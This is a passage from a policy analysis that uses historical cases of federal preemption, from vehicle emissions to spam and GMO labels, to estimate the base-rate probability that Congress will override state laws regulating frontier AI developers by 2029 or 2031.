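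Pork producers had also sued, arguing that Proposition 12 placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate trade because California eats about 13% of the country's pork and gets nearly all of it from other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for California by 5 votes to 4. The ruling left Congress free to override the law, and the industry's allies introduced a new preemption bill within weeks. This fits well with Hills's argument that companies go to Congress when they can't win in court. The ruling should also make it harder for AI companies to overturn a state law merely because it affects their business nationwide.

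The House Agriculture Committee approved a narrower version in its 2024 farm bill, which covered livestock but left state egg laws alone. That bill never reached the House floor, and Congress extended the old farm law instead. The committee put similar livestock language into another farm bill in March 2026. By then, some pork producers had rebuilt their barns to sell to California and wanted to keep its law, so the industry was no longer united. Counting this patchwork as intact in December assumes that no farm bill with the livestock provision has become law since March. That assumption is likely to be correct, given the Senate's past resistance.

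A farm bill is a less reliable way to pass preemption than the annual defense authorization act. Congress has passed a defense act every year since the early 1960s, but it often extends an old farm law when negotiations stall. Even so, negotiators cut King's provision when Congress did pass a farm bill, and they could do the same to an AI provision in a defense act.

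## Cases in which Congress replaced or froze state laws

Congress sometimes ends a patchwork, and it can act within two or three years. It overrode or froze state laws on each of the eight subjects in this table.

| Subject | First state law | Federal preemption | Years between | Federal rule in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | California, 1960 | 1967 | 7½ | National exhaust limits; California may set stricter ones |
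| Appliance efficiency | California, 1974 | 1987 | 13 | Minimum efficiency standards |
| Credit reporting | California, 1975, or earlier | 1996, made permanent in 2003 | At least 21 | New duties for banks and credit bureaus |
| Nutrition labels | State bills in the late 1980s | 1990 | About 3 | Mandatory labels |
| Taxes on internet access | Mid-1990s | 1998, made permanent in 2016 | About 3 | None |
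| Spam | Nevada, 1997 | 2003 | 6½ | Right to opt out; ban on deceptive messages |
| Genetically modified food labels | Connecticut, 2013 | 2016 | 3 | Disclosure, which can be a code to scan |
| Plastic microbeads | Illinois, 2014 | 2015 | 1½ | National ban |

Some of these intervals are rough. For example, the food labeling count starts from Connecticut's law, which never took effect, and starting from Vermont's would give two years instead of three. Internet access taxes have no clear first statute, because states mostly applied existing sales taxes to a new service.

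### Vehicle emissions

In April 1960 California created a board to certify devices that reduce pollution from cars. Once the board approved two devices, carmakers would have a year to start fitting them to most new cars sold in the state. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline on a website for car enthusiasts, reports that in January 1964 a committee of the carmakers' trade association set a goal of delaying compliance with the exhaust rules until the 1967 models. That June the board approved four exhaust devices from outside companies, which moved the deadline up to the 1966 models. Two months later the main American carmakers announced that they could equip most of their 1966 California cars with their own systems after all.

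Congress took up motor vehicle pollution partly because California asked it to. A 1964 federal report suggested that the country needed national standards, and a new Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie held its first hearing in Los Angeles. According to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*, Governor Pat Brown testified there that the state could not control the problem without federal action.

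Carmakers still wanted no federal rule. At another hearing that June, they told Muskie that smog was a local matter and that other places would need different controls. He asked them, "how many different automobiles are we going to manufacture, 50?" The carmakers called for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own.

In October 1965 Congress gave a federal department power to set emissions standards for new cars, but left unclear whether states could still set stricter ones. The first federal limits, published in March 1966 for the 1968 models, matched California's existing limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for all but the smallest engines. The national rule was therefore largely based on California's before Congress decided whether states could set their own.

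That decision came in November 1967. By then several other states were preparing to follow California, and the companies argued that they needed a single standard to avoid undue costs. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* recounts that Congress at first favored preempting all 50 states, until California's delegation won an exception. Without naming California, the statute required the federal government to waive preemption, under certain conditions, for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done.

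Advocates of regulation therefore got national limits, and California, the most ambitious state, could still try stricter ones. Carmakers had to meet two standards, which was more than the one they had asked for but fewer than the 51 they had feared. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly, which spread the stricter rules without requiring carmakers to build a third kind of car.

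This arrangement worked for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counts more than 100 waivers but only one refusal and one withdrawal. By 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards, and together with California they accounted for about 40% of new car registrations.

But in spring 2025 the House voted to cancel three of California's newest waivers. The Senate agreed in May, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. Republicans avoided the filibuster by using a procedure for canceling recent agency decisions. ESG Dive quotes a letter warning that a future majority could use this precedent against decades of other agency decisions. California's members of Congress now have reason to distrust an exception that depends on a federal agency's approval.

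A similar exception for AI would protect states that had passed frontier developer laws before some date. It would address much of the objection California's leaders made to the 2022 privacy bill. But a ceiling with this exception would help AI companies far less than it helped carmakers. A carmaker could build one version for California and another for everyone else, whereas a frontier developer usually offers the same model everywhere. If California kept the right to set stricter rules, its law would still in effect apply nationwide.

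### Spam

Nevada passed the first state law against unsolicited commercial email in 1997. By late 2003, 36 states had such laws and spam made up more than half of all email, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003). House committee staff later counted 38 states. Most of these laws were fairly easy for an honest marketer to follow. California, for example, required advertisers to begin the subject line with "ADV:".

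In September 2003 California replaced that labeling rule with a much stricter law. FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law* explains that the law banned unsolicited advertising email unless the recipient had expressly consented or already had a business relationship with the advertiser. It covered any message sent from California or to a California address. An email address usually doesn't reveal where its owner lives, so a cautious company would have had to follow the California rule for everyone. The law also let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

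Marketers had about three months to stop the California law. They "aggressively lobbied" Congress to finish a federal bill before it could take effect, according to *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1* (Archie, 2003). The Senate had passed its version unanimously in October. Congress gave final approval on 8 December, and President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, according to Holland & Knight (2003). The act took effect on the day the California law would have.

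The federal act lets companies send commercial email until the recipient tells them to stop. It bans false sender information and misleading subject lines, but ordinary recipients can't sue. State attorneys general had opposed the bill because they thought it had too many loopholes and would be hard to enforce. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* identifies preemption of the state laws as the main reason industry supported the bill.

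A savings clause preserved state laws against false or deceptive email, and the Congressional Research Service (2004) notes that general state laws on matters such as trespass and contract also survived. The federal law gave some protection to people in states without a spam law, but Californians lost a consent requirement that was weeks from taking effect.

Some state AI laws also have future start dates, but none threatens an industry the way California's spam rule did. A company that relied on unsolicited email might not have survived a rule requiring consent, whereas a frontier developer can easily afford an auditor. Colorado's original AI Act was a closer parallel, but the state replaced it shortly before it was due to start. Congress faces much less pressure to act when a state softens its own law before the deadline.

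### Genetically modified food labels

In 2013, Connecticut became the first state to require labels on genetically modified food, and Maine soon followed. As Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, both laws would take effect only if enough other states passed similar laws, so food companies didn't have to change anything yet. Vermont's law, signed in May 2014, had no such condition and gave companies until 1 July 2016 to comply.

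The companies first asked Congress to ban state labeling requirements and leave labeling voluntary. The House passed a bill to do this in July 2015 by 275 votes to 150. In March 2016 a similar bill got 48 votes in the Senate, 12 short of the number needed to end debate. Some large companies stopped waiting for Congress. Campbell Soup had endorsed a mandatory national label in January, and General Mills announced two days after the Senate vote that it would put Vermont's labels on its products nationwide, because it couldn't run a separate system for one small state.

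The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee, Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow, then worked out a compromise that required companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients but let them use words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. In July the Senate passed it 63–30 and the House 306–117. President Obama signed it on 29 July.

This comparison is unusually clean because the same Senate, in the same year, rejected preemption without a federal requirement and accepted it with one. The version with the requirement won 15 more votes, even though the requirement was not strong. Some votes may also have changed between March and July because Vermont's law took effect, so the concession may not explain the whole gain.

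Supporters of labeling got less than the votes suggest. States lost their power to require labels as soon as the act was signed, but companies did not have to comply with the federal rules until 2022. So for more than five years, neither state nor federal law required American food companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients. An AI statute could create the same gap if it preempted state safety laws immediately but had a federal agency write the replacement rules later. Negotiators who care about the federal duties will probably want preemption to start on the same day as those duties.

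A weak compromise on AI would probably be harder to pass, for two reasons. First, Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, so a senator could vote for a weak label without seeming to endanger anyone. Many AI experts, however, think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Second, California has 52 House members to Vermont's one.

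### Credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people rights over the files that credit bureaus keep on them, and it mostly let states go further. Several did, including Vermont, which entitled its residents to a free credit report every year. Congress returned to the subject in the early 1990s after complaints about errors, including a bureau's wrongly marking taxpayers throughout Norwich, Vermont, as delinquent. A reform bill failed in the House in 1992 amid a dispute over preemption.

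In September 1996 Congress passed a version as part of a large spending act. Banks and other lenders took on new duties to report accurate information and investigate disputes. In return they got a ceiling on state rules, but only on certain subjects, such as how quickly a bureau must resolve a dispute and what a bank may share with its affiliated companies. Some existing state laws on these subjects stayed in force. The ceiling was due to expire on 1 January 2004.

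The sunset wouldn't have automatically revived the displaced state laws. A state would have had to pass a new law after that date, declare in it that the law was meant to supplement the federal act, and offer consumers more protection than the act did. Companies could therefore expect state rules to return gradually, and California would probably have acted early. In August 2003 it passed a financial privacy law that let customers limit what banks shared with their affiliates.

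Congress made the ceiling permanent 28 days before it was due to expire. President Bush signed the law on 4 December 2003, 12 days before he signed the spam act. The original bill had passed the House 392–30 and the Senate 95–2. The law gave consumers nationwide a free annual credit report from each national bureau, which only seven states had required, and new protections against identity theft. It also added to the list of subjects on which states could not legislate.

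The credit reporting sunset gave consumer groups a second chance to bargain. If the 1996 ceiling had been permanent, lenders would have had no reason to accept more duties in 2003. A sunset could do the same for AI, because developers would have to ask Congress for an extension when the public might know much more about the dangers. It could also make a first deal easier to reach, because supporters of state laws could see the loss as temporary, although the credit reporting case suggests that it might not be.

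### Appliances, nutrition labels and microbeads

California created an energy commission in 1974 with the power to set efficiency standards for appliances, and other states later set their own. In 1978, Congress told the federal Energy Department to write national standards, but under President Reagan the department decided that most appliances didn't need any. A federal appeals court rejected that decision in 1985. Manufacturers, facing more state rules and an uncertain federal process, negotiated a bill with environmental groups. Reagan vetoed it in late 1986 and signed a nearly identical one in March 1987. The law itself set minimum standards for common appliances and preempted most state standards for the same products.

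In *Federal Climate Policy Successes*, Karapin and Vogel find that differing state rules played a major part in leading carmakers and appliance makers to support stricter but more uniform federal rules. They distinguish state rules on products, which burden companies across the country, from state rules on how local plants make their products, which mainly affect companies in that state. By this distinction, the frontier developer laws resemble appliance standards, since they apply to a developer wherever it trains its models. Karapin and Vogel looked for factors that successful policies shared and did not compare those policies with the major failures, so their study can't show how often pressure from state product rules leads to a federal law.

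Congress did set federal appliance standards, but it had to rely on the Energy Department to update them, and the department repeatedly missed its deadlines. The legal scholar Carlson called the resulting system "a mess". AI changes much faster than appliances, so a federal AI standard that states could not exceed would become outdated sooner if it depended on a slow agency for updates.

Preemption came faster for nutrition labeling. In the late 1980s many states considered labeling bills, and food companies began lobbying for preemption before most of those bills had passed. The first Bush administration initially doubted that preemption was necessary, while state officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The 1990 act addressed the concern about enforcement by letting states enforce the federal rules but not change them. That division might suit AI too, because state attorneys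 general would keep a role even if Congress wrote the rules.

Microbeads are tiny plastic particles that companies added to face scrubs and toothpaste, and that pass through sewage plants into lakes. Illinois banned them in June 2014. Eight more states did so by October 2015, when California passed a stricter ban that did not exempt biodegradable plastics. Major companies had already promised to stop using microbeads, so a single definition and timetable mattered more to them than keeping the product. In December 2015 Congress banned all plastic microbeads in rinse-off cosmetics, starting in 2017, and overrode differing state rules. Both chambers passed the bill without a recorded vote. The federal ban started sooner than California's and also had no exemption for biodegradable plastics, so state officials had little reason to defend their own laws.

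### Which federal laws were a fair exchange

Four of the eight federal laws, those on vehicle emissions, appliances, nutrition labels and microbeads, replaced state rules with a substantial national one. The spam and food labeling acts mainly weakened protection, since Congress passed each to override a particular strict state law and replaced it with something much easier for companies. Credit reporting falls in between, because consumers gained new rights both times but states lost the power to improve on several of them. The ban on taxing internet access put no federal rule in place of the state laws.

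This sorting depends partly on where a person lived. A shopper in Texas had no right to know about genetically modified ingredients before 2016 and has a weak one now. Even the spam act improved the law in more than a dozen states. Almost any federal rule looks like a gain in a state that has none, which helps explain why members of Congress from those states often accept terms that members from California and Vermont reject. Only a few states regulate frontier developers, so a modest federal safety law could likewise give most of the country rules it doesn't have now.

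Party control mostly matches how strong the federal rules were. Democrats controlled both chambers when Congress passed the vehicle emissions, appliance and nutrition labeling laws, all of which had substantial federal rules. Republicans controlled both chambers for the spam act, the food labeling act, the internet tax moratorium and both credit reporting laws. The microbead ban, which also passed under Republican control, is an exception, and many Democrats voted for several of the weaker laws. Eight cases chosen because Congress acted can't establish a general rule.

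The appliance and nutrition laws are still the most useful precedents for the next two years, because each was a deal between a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Neither president was eager at first, but both signed demanding federal rules into law once industry preferred them to state laws. If Congress preempts state AI laws in 2027 or 2028, the result is more likely to look like the appliance law than the spam act. That would require AI companies to want a national rule enough to accept real duties, and so far state laws have put less pressure on them than appliance makers faced.

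### The internet tax moratorium as a precedent

The main precedent for freezing state laws without setting federal rules concerns taxes. In the mid-1990s, some states began taxing monthly internet access fees. No accident or scandal drew Congress's attention. Internet companies argued that taxes from thousands of state and local authorities could stunt a new industry. They had opposed both state and federal taxes from the start, so they never had to change their position.

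In October 1998 Congress included a three-year moratorium on some internet taxes in a year-end spending act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), the moratorium barred new state and local taxes on internet access and "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on online commerce, such as a higher sales tax on a book bought online than on the same book in a shop. States and localities could still collect ordinary sales taxes, and a grandfather clause let 13 states keep their existing taxes on internet access. Congress also set up a commission to study the subject.

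Congress extended the moratorium eight times. The first three extensions, in 2001, 2004 and 2007, were separate laws. The second passed 13 months after the moratorium lapsed in November 2003. Congress passed the other five in 2014 and 2015 as parts of spending laws, and one of those extensions lasted 11 days.

Each extension let both sides reopen the terms. Some states had taxed high-speed connections over phone lines by classing them as telecommunications, so in 2004 Congress rewrote the definition of internet access to cover these connections. It also excluded internet phone calls, which states wanted to tax, from the ban. The Tax Adviser (2015) describes months of hearings before the 2007 extension on whether to make the ban permanent, extend it again or let it expire. President Bush signed that extension the day before the deadline.

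Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade law, which the Senate passed by 75 votes to 20, according to The Tax Adviser's *Ban on state and local internet tax* (2016). State governments and shops had hoped to trade the ban for a bill letting states collect sales tax from out-of-state online sellers. CommLawBlog's *Congress Puts Kibosh on Certain State and Local Internet-Related Taxes* (2016) reports that they got only a promise that Congress would consider the bill. Congress never passed it, and the states instead won the power in the Supreme Court two years later. Supporters of AI regulation who accept preemption now in return for federal rules in a later bill risk never getting those rules from Congress.

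Congress eventually also banned the taxes it had at first allowed some states to keep. By 2016 only about half of those 13 states still taxed internet access, and the permanent law gave them until 30 June 2020 to stop. Seven states were collecting a combined $563 million a year. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) published a presentation warning that every state could lose money, because providers might challenge older taxes that the grandfather clause had also protected.

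This history looks encouraging for supporters of an AI moratorium. Congress froze state action on a new technology without replacing it with federal rules, renewed the freeze for 17 years and then made it permanent. It did so with bipartisan votes under presidents of both parties.

Most of this doesn't carry over to regulation. When a state can't tax internet access, nobody loses protection from a danger, and the state can raise the money some other way. One estimate put the forgone revenue at up to $6.5 billion a year, but it assumes that every state would have imposed the tax, which the Congressional Research Service considers unlikely. Several of the 13 states dropped their taxes voluntarily, and California passed its own moratorium in 1999. If Congress barred states from regulating AI and set no federal rules, some risks would have no specific rule, and states would have no substitute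 for the laws they lost.

The internet tax moratorium also benefited anyone with an internet connection. Internet users could see that a tax would raise their monthly bills, so voting for the moratorium was close to voting for a tax cut. An AI moratorium would mainly help developers, at least at first, and its supporters have to persuade voters that they would eventually benefit from faster progress or cheaper products.

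The 1998 moratorium also restricted states less than the AI moratorium the House passed in 2025. It applied mainly to taxes that states had not yet imposed, and its grandfather clause let the states with the most at stake keep their taxes for nearly 22 years. The House's AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws. An AI freeze modeled on the tax moratorium would leave the California, New York and Illinois laws in place and stop other states from adding more. That would be easier to pass, but developers would still have to comply with the laws that affect them most. The tax moratorium also doesn't resolve the constitutional doubts that *Murphy* raised about a bare moratorium, because Congress wrote it 20 years before that decision.

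Temporary freezes can last, and that lesson does carry over to AI. Each expiry date gave companies a reason to lobby and Congress a deadline, and for the last few years party leaders could extend the ban by adding a few lines to a spending bill. Opponents had to win every time because supporters could accept another short extension and try again. A three-year AI freeze could easily follow the same course if it passed. Opponents who know this history will treat a sunset as a smaller concession than it appears, and will probably ask for federal duties as well.

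## The conditions that preceded preemption and the base rate

Congress overrode or froze state law on eight of the thirteen subjects most useful for a forecast about AI. State laws on the other five are still in force. Comparing the two groups may show what tends to happen before Congress acts, and the thirteen cases together give a rough base rate for how often it acts.

### Seven conditions

The theories and case histories suggest seven conditions that might make preemption more likely. The words in brackets are the column headings in the table below.

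1. No single national product or practice can satisfy all the state laws at once (conflict).
2. A strict state law is due to take effect within about a year (deadline).
3. The main companies affected back the same bill (united industry).
4. The bill contains federal rules that organized supporters of regulation accept (accepted rule).
5. The measure can travel in a must-pass bill, or an earlier provision is about to expire (vehicle).
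6. Members of both parties sponsor or back the bill in both chambers (both parties).
7. No member with the power to stop the bill is defending a home-state law (no defender).

For the first eight subjects, the entries describe the first federal statute that overrode or froze state law. For the last five, they describe a leading federal attempt that has not become law. "Partly" means the condition held in only one chamber or for only some of the groups involved, except in the last column, where it means Congress exempted some existing state laws.

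| Subject | Conflict | Deadline | United industry | Accepted rule | Vehicle | Both parties | No defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preempted** | | | | | | | |
| Vehicle emissions, 1967 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Appliance efficiency, 1987 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit reporting, 1996 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
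| Internet access taxes, 1998 | Not applicable | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Spam, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microbeads, 2015 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Modified food labels, 2016 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Not preempted** | | | | | | | |
| Breach notification, 2009 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Farm animal housing, 2013 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
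| Driverless cars, 2017–18 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer privacy, 2022 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| College athletes' pay, 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. For instance, privacy gets a "yes" for the deadline because a stronger version of California's law was due to take effect less than six months after the 2022 committee vote.

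### Conditions that appear in both groups

State laws rarely truly conflict in these cases, although companies nearly always tell Congress that they do, and inconsistent state rules are central to DeShazo and Freeman's theory of defensive preemption. A company could usually obey every state by following the strictest one, as General Mills did when it put Vermont's labels on food sold nationwide. The clearest exception is breach notification, where no single letter satisfies every state, and that patchwork has lasted 24 years. Companies seem to ask for preemption because the strictest state's rule is expensive, or because they fear what other states will do next.

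Deadlines don't distinguish the cases where Congress preempted state laws from the cases where it didn't, either. Congress overrode California's spam law just before it took effect and Vermont's labeling law just after. But California's egg rule and its stronger privacy law both took effect on schedule without a federal response. Deadlines may have more effect on when Congress acts than on whether it acts.

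Congress has usually preempted state laws without relying on must-pass bills. Six of the eight preemptive statutes passed as ordinary legislation. Only the credit reporting ceiling and the internet tax moratorium first became law inside spending acts. Supporters of preemption failed when they tried the same method for driverless cars and farm animals.

Preemption has just failed again on farm animals. The Save Our Bacon Act, a successor to Steve King's provision, would have canceled California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs. Conditions looked favorable because President Trump wanted a farm bill and Republicans had less than three weeks to pass one (Moynihan, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, 2026). Pork producers had also been pressing for a national answer to the California law (Southeast AgNET, *NPPC Expresses Support for Farm Bill 2.0*, 2026).

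A group of House Republicans warned party leaders that the provision could wreck the farm bill negotiations, according to *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). On 6 December the leaders of the two agriculture committees released a compromise bill that left it out, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026).

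Humane World Action Fund, an advocacy group that fought the provision, counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008. Its *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) also says that more than 200 members of Congress from both parties opposed the provision this year. Attaching a preemption provision to a must-pass bill helps only while leaders think the bill can pass with the provision in it.

An expiring law may not force a decision either. Wilson (2026) reports in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that Congress has never renewed the main federal transportation programs on schedule. This year Congress extended the old law until 11 December, which also delayed a decision on the House committee's rules for driverless trucks.

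A powerful member of Congress who defends a state law can stop a preemption bill, as Nancy Pelosi did with privacy in 2022. But no such member blocked preemption on the other four subjects where Congress has not acted. When Congress did preempt state laws, it tended to exempt those with strong defenders. California kept its own emissions standards, and 13 states kept their internet access taxes for a time.

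### Conditions that separate the groups

All eight successful preemption bills had a united industry and support from both parties in both chambers. Of the five subjects where state laws remain, driverless cars had both conditions and the other four had neither.

A split this lopsided would be unlikely if these conditions had nothing to do with preemption. If nine of the thirteen cases have an unrelated condition, the chance that all eight preempted cases are among those nine is 5/715, or 0.7%. If the seven conditions are independent of each other, the chance that at least one shows such a split is about 5%.

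All of the table entries depend on judgements made after the outcome was known, but the calculation uses them as facts. For example, Congress overrode the state labeling laws, so it is easy to regard Campbell Soup's break with other food companies as minor and call the industry united. If the bill had failed, the same disagreement would look like a reason why.

The college sports bill is a useful test because its outcome is still undecided. Five Democrats and five Republicans lead or cosponsor the Senate bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Passes Protect College Sports Act 77-22* (2026). It also quotes Maria Cantwell saying that athletes would gain a right to sue over health and safety violations.

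The concessions to athletes' advocates look substantial on paper. The first title of Senate Legislative Counsel's September draft, the *Protect College Sports Act of 2026* (2026), has 29 sections. Only one is headed "Relationship to existing law", while others cover medical care, academic protections and an ombudsman for athletes.

The table still has "no" for a united industry because the athletic conferences disagree about the bill, and "partly" for an accepted rule because some of the athletes' allies want more. If the House passes the bill, anyone compiling the table later will be tempted to change both entries to "yes".

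Backing from both parties also partly describes success instead of predicting it, because a bill rarely passes both chambers without some votes from each party. A stricter condition would count only sponsors who signed on before the first committee vote. Those sponsors would be harder to identify for the older statutes but easy to track for an AI bill.

Even if every entry were correct, thirteen cases would be too few to show how much each of seven conditions matters. A united industry and bipartisan support appear in exactly the same nine cases, so the data can't separate their effects. Perhaps a united industry attracts sponsors from both parties, or a bipartisan bill attracts the industry's support.

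Many ways of combining the conditions would fit the past cases equally well but make different predictions about AI. For example, one could say that Congress preempts state law when it has a united industry, backing from both parties, and either a deadline or an accepted rule. That sorts ten of the cases perfectly, if "partly" counts as "no" and the credit reporting, nutrition and internet tax laws are set aside. But seven yes-or-no conditions allow 128 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them, so at least 118 are untested.

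Other explanations could account for the same cases. For example, the seven conditions leave out the regional rivalry that Johnston emphasizes. The table is most useful as a list of things to look for. A split industry or one-party sponsorship should lower the estimated probability of preemption, but there is no sound way to calculate by how much.

### The base rate

Counting how the patchworks ended requires fewer judgements than coding the conditions that preceded preemption. The main count uses ten of the thirteen subjects. It leaves out internet taxes, because they concern taxation and have no clear first statute; nutrition labels, because food companies went to Congress when most state proposals were still bills; and credit reporting, because Congress had already legislated on it in 1970.

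Each patchwork starts with the first state statute and ends when the president signs a preemptive law, or on 6 December 2026 if that hasn't happened. The figures below are rounded to the nearest half year.

| Patchwork | First state law | Preempted | Patchwork-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | 1960 | 1967 | 7½ |
| Appliance efficiency | 1974 | 1987 | 13 |
| Spam | 1997 | 2003 | 6½ |
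| Modified food labels | 2013 | 2016 | 3 |
| Microbeads | 2014 | 2015 | 1½ |
| Breach notification | 2002 | No | 24 |
| Farm animal housing | 2010 | No | 16½ |
| Driverless cars | 2011 | No | 15½ |
| Consumer privacy | 2018 | No | 8½ |
| College athletes' pay | 2019 | No | 7 |
| Total | | 5 | 103 |

The farm animal laws survive because the new farm bill does not override them. Regulation of driverless cars was still left to states and cities in October, according to *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (Aued, 2026).

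Once Congress preempts a patchwork, the count excludes it permanently. That seems reasonable, because preemption can last for decades. The law review article *Obsolescent Preemption* recounts that in April 2023 a federal appeals court struck down Berkeley's ban on natural gas, holding that a federal energy conservation statute overrode it. The same statute contains the appliance standards.

Five endings in 103 patchwork-years give an annual hazard, h, of 0.0485. With the formula P = 1 − exp(−ht), where t is time in years, the chance of preemption is 0.4% by 3 January 2027, 10% by January 2029 and 18% by January 2031.

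With only five endings, chance could have moved the result a long way. The 90% interval for the true hazard runs from 1.9% to 10.2% a year. At 1.9%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing five or more endings in 103 patchwork-years, and at 10.2%, only a 5% chance of seeing five or fewer. The interval corresponds to a chance of 4% to 19% by January 2029, and 8% to 34% by January 2031.

This base rate applies better to a narrow federal ceiling than to a sweeping bar on state AI laws. Each of the five statutes covered one kind of product or practice and replaced the state laws with some federal rule. None displaced state law on both the development and use of a technology as general as AI.

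### How much the result depends on the cases

The table below shows how the estimate changes under different choices.

| Version of the count | Endings | Patchwork-years | Annual hazard | By January 2029 | By January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 5 | 103 | 4.9% | 10% | 18% |
| Add internet taxes and nutrition labels | 7 | 109 | 6.4% | 13% | 23% |
| Add those two and credit reporting | 8 | 130 | 6.2% | 12% | 22% |
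| Add state climate rules, not preempted | 5 | 122 | 4.1% | 8% | 15% |
| Start at the second state's law | 4 | About 78 | 5.1% | 10% | 19% |
| Spam, breach notification and privacy only | 1 | 39 | 2.6% | 5% | 10% |
| College sports bill becomes law this month | 6 | 103 | 5.8% | 12% | 21% |

Most versions fall between 4% and 6.5% a year. The climate version assumes 19 patchwork-years, counted from DeShazo and Freeman's 2007 article, although some state rules are older. Leaving out one case at a time gives a similar range, from 3.9% without microbeads to 6.3% without breach notification.

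Measuring from the second state's law excludes vehicle emissions, because only California had set exhaust standards when Congress acted, so there was no patchwork yet. Some of the dates for the other second laws are approximate, but moving them by a year or so would barely change the result.

The digital version, which might seem the most relevant to AI, gives the lowest estimate. However, it is based on only one ending, so its 90% interval runs from 0.1% to 12% a year. Adding internet taxes would give two endings in 42 patchwork-years, or 4.8% a year, which is almost the same as the main count. The digital cases are therefore weak evidence that Congress treats technology differently from other subjects.

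A vote on the college sports bill could change the count within days. If the bill becomes law, the estimated chance of AI preemption by January 2029 rises by only about two percentage points. The episode would matter more as evidence of how the current Congress makes deals.

Congress ended patchworks at similar rates under divided and unified government. In about 58 of the 103 patchwork-years, no single party controlled the presidency and both chambers. Congress ended three patchworks in those years, a hazard of 5.2%, and two in the other 45, a hazard of 4.4%. With so few endings, a moderate effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed, but these counts give no reason to lower the forecast just because control will be divided from January 2027.

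A better reason to lower the 4.9% hazard is that Congress hasn't ended any of these patchworks since July 2016. All five endings came in the first 56 or so patchwork-years, and none in the 47 since. If the hazard had been constant, that would happen about 5% of the time. This figure makes the quiet period look more surprising than it is, because the period by definition starts just after the last ending. But the quiet period fits the common view that polarization has made it harder to pass laws, and someone who accepts that view should choose a hazard below 4.9%.

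### Whether older patchworks are safer

If there is a window for preemption, as Fu and Phillips-Robins claim, Congress should be less likely to preempt state laws in any given year once those laws become entrenched. The ten cases tend to fit this pattern.

| Age of patchwork | Endings | Patchwork-years | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four years | 2 | 36½ | 5.5% |
| Years five to eight | 2 | 29 | 6.9% |
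| After eight years | 1 | 37½ | 2.7% |

The hazard after eight years is less than half the hazard before then. However, if age made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that at most one of the five endings came after the eighth year. Credit reporting also weakens the pattern, because Congress first imposed that ceiling at least 21 years after the first state law. Including this case raises the hazard after eight years to 4.0%.

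A falling hazard would not prove that entrenchment protects state laws. Suppose half of all patchworks are easy for Congress to end, with a constant hazard of 15% a year, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1% a year. The average hazard starts at 8%. After eight years, 30% of the easy ones and 92% of the hard ones remain, so the average hazard among the survivors is 4.4%. The average falls because most of the easy patchworks have ended, even though no individual patchwork has become safer.

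The two explanations have different implications for AI. If entrenchment protects state laws, delay favors the states, and companies have reason to push for a statute soon. If the decline comes from a mixture of easy and hard subjects, each year without a statute suggests that AI is one of the hard ones, but waiting doesn't itself reduce the odds.

State AI laws are still young on either view. Using the 6.1% hazard for the first eight years would raise the estimate for January 2029 from 10% to 12%, but this adjustment is optional because the age pattern is so weak.

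### The effect of choosing famous cases

The main count has five preempted patchworks and five that remain. The even split helps when comparing conditions, but it is a poor basis for a base rate because it reflects how many cases of each kind were selected. The true share of patchworks that are preempted could be very different, and the 90% interval doesn't account for this.

Some of the hundreds of preemptive statutes in the inventories probably ended small patchworks that few people remember, and including those missing cases would raise the estimate. There must also be many subjects like occupational licensing that states still regulate without much notice, since nobody writes a history of a bill that Congress never seriously considered. Including those would lower the estimate.

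The annual rate could be quite different with another mix of preempted and surviving patchworks. If there are really three surviving patchworks for every preempted one, and the survivors have lasted about as long as the five in the table, the count becomes five endings in 246 patchwork-years, or 2.0% a year. If there are instead two preempted patchworks for every survivor, it becomes ten endings in 134½ patchwork-years, or 7.4% a year.

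The first error seems more likely, because federal statutes leave a public record, unlike uneventful patchworks. But AI should be compared with subjects on which organized companies have seriously asked Congress for a national rule, which excludes many of the uneventful patchworks. A rate of 5% a year is therefore a reasonable starting point, though anything from about 2% to 8% is plausible. That range implies a 4% to 15% chance of preemption by January 2029 and an 8% to 28% chance by January 2031.

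## Attempts to preempt state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

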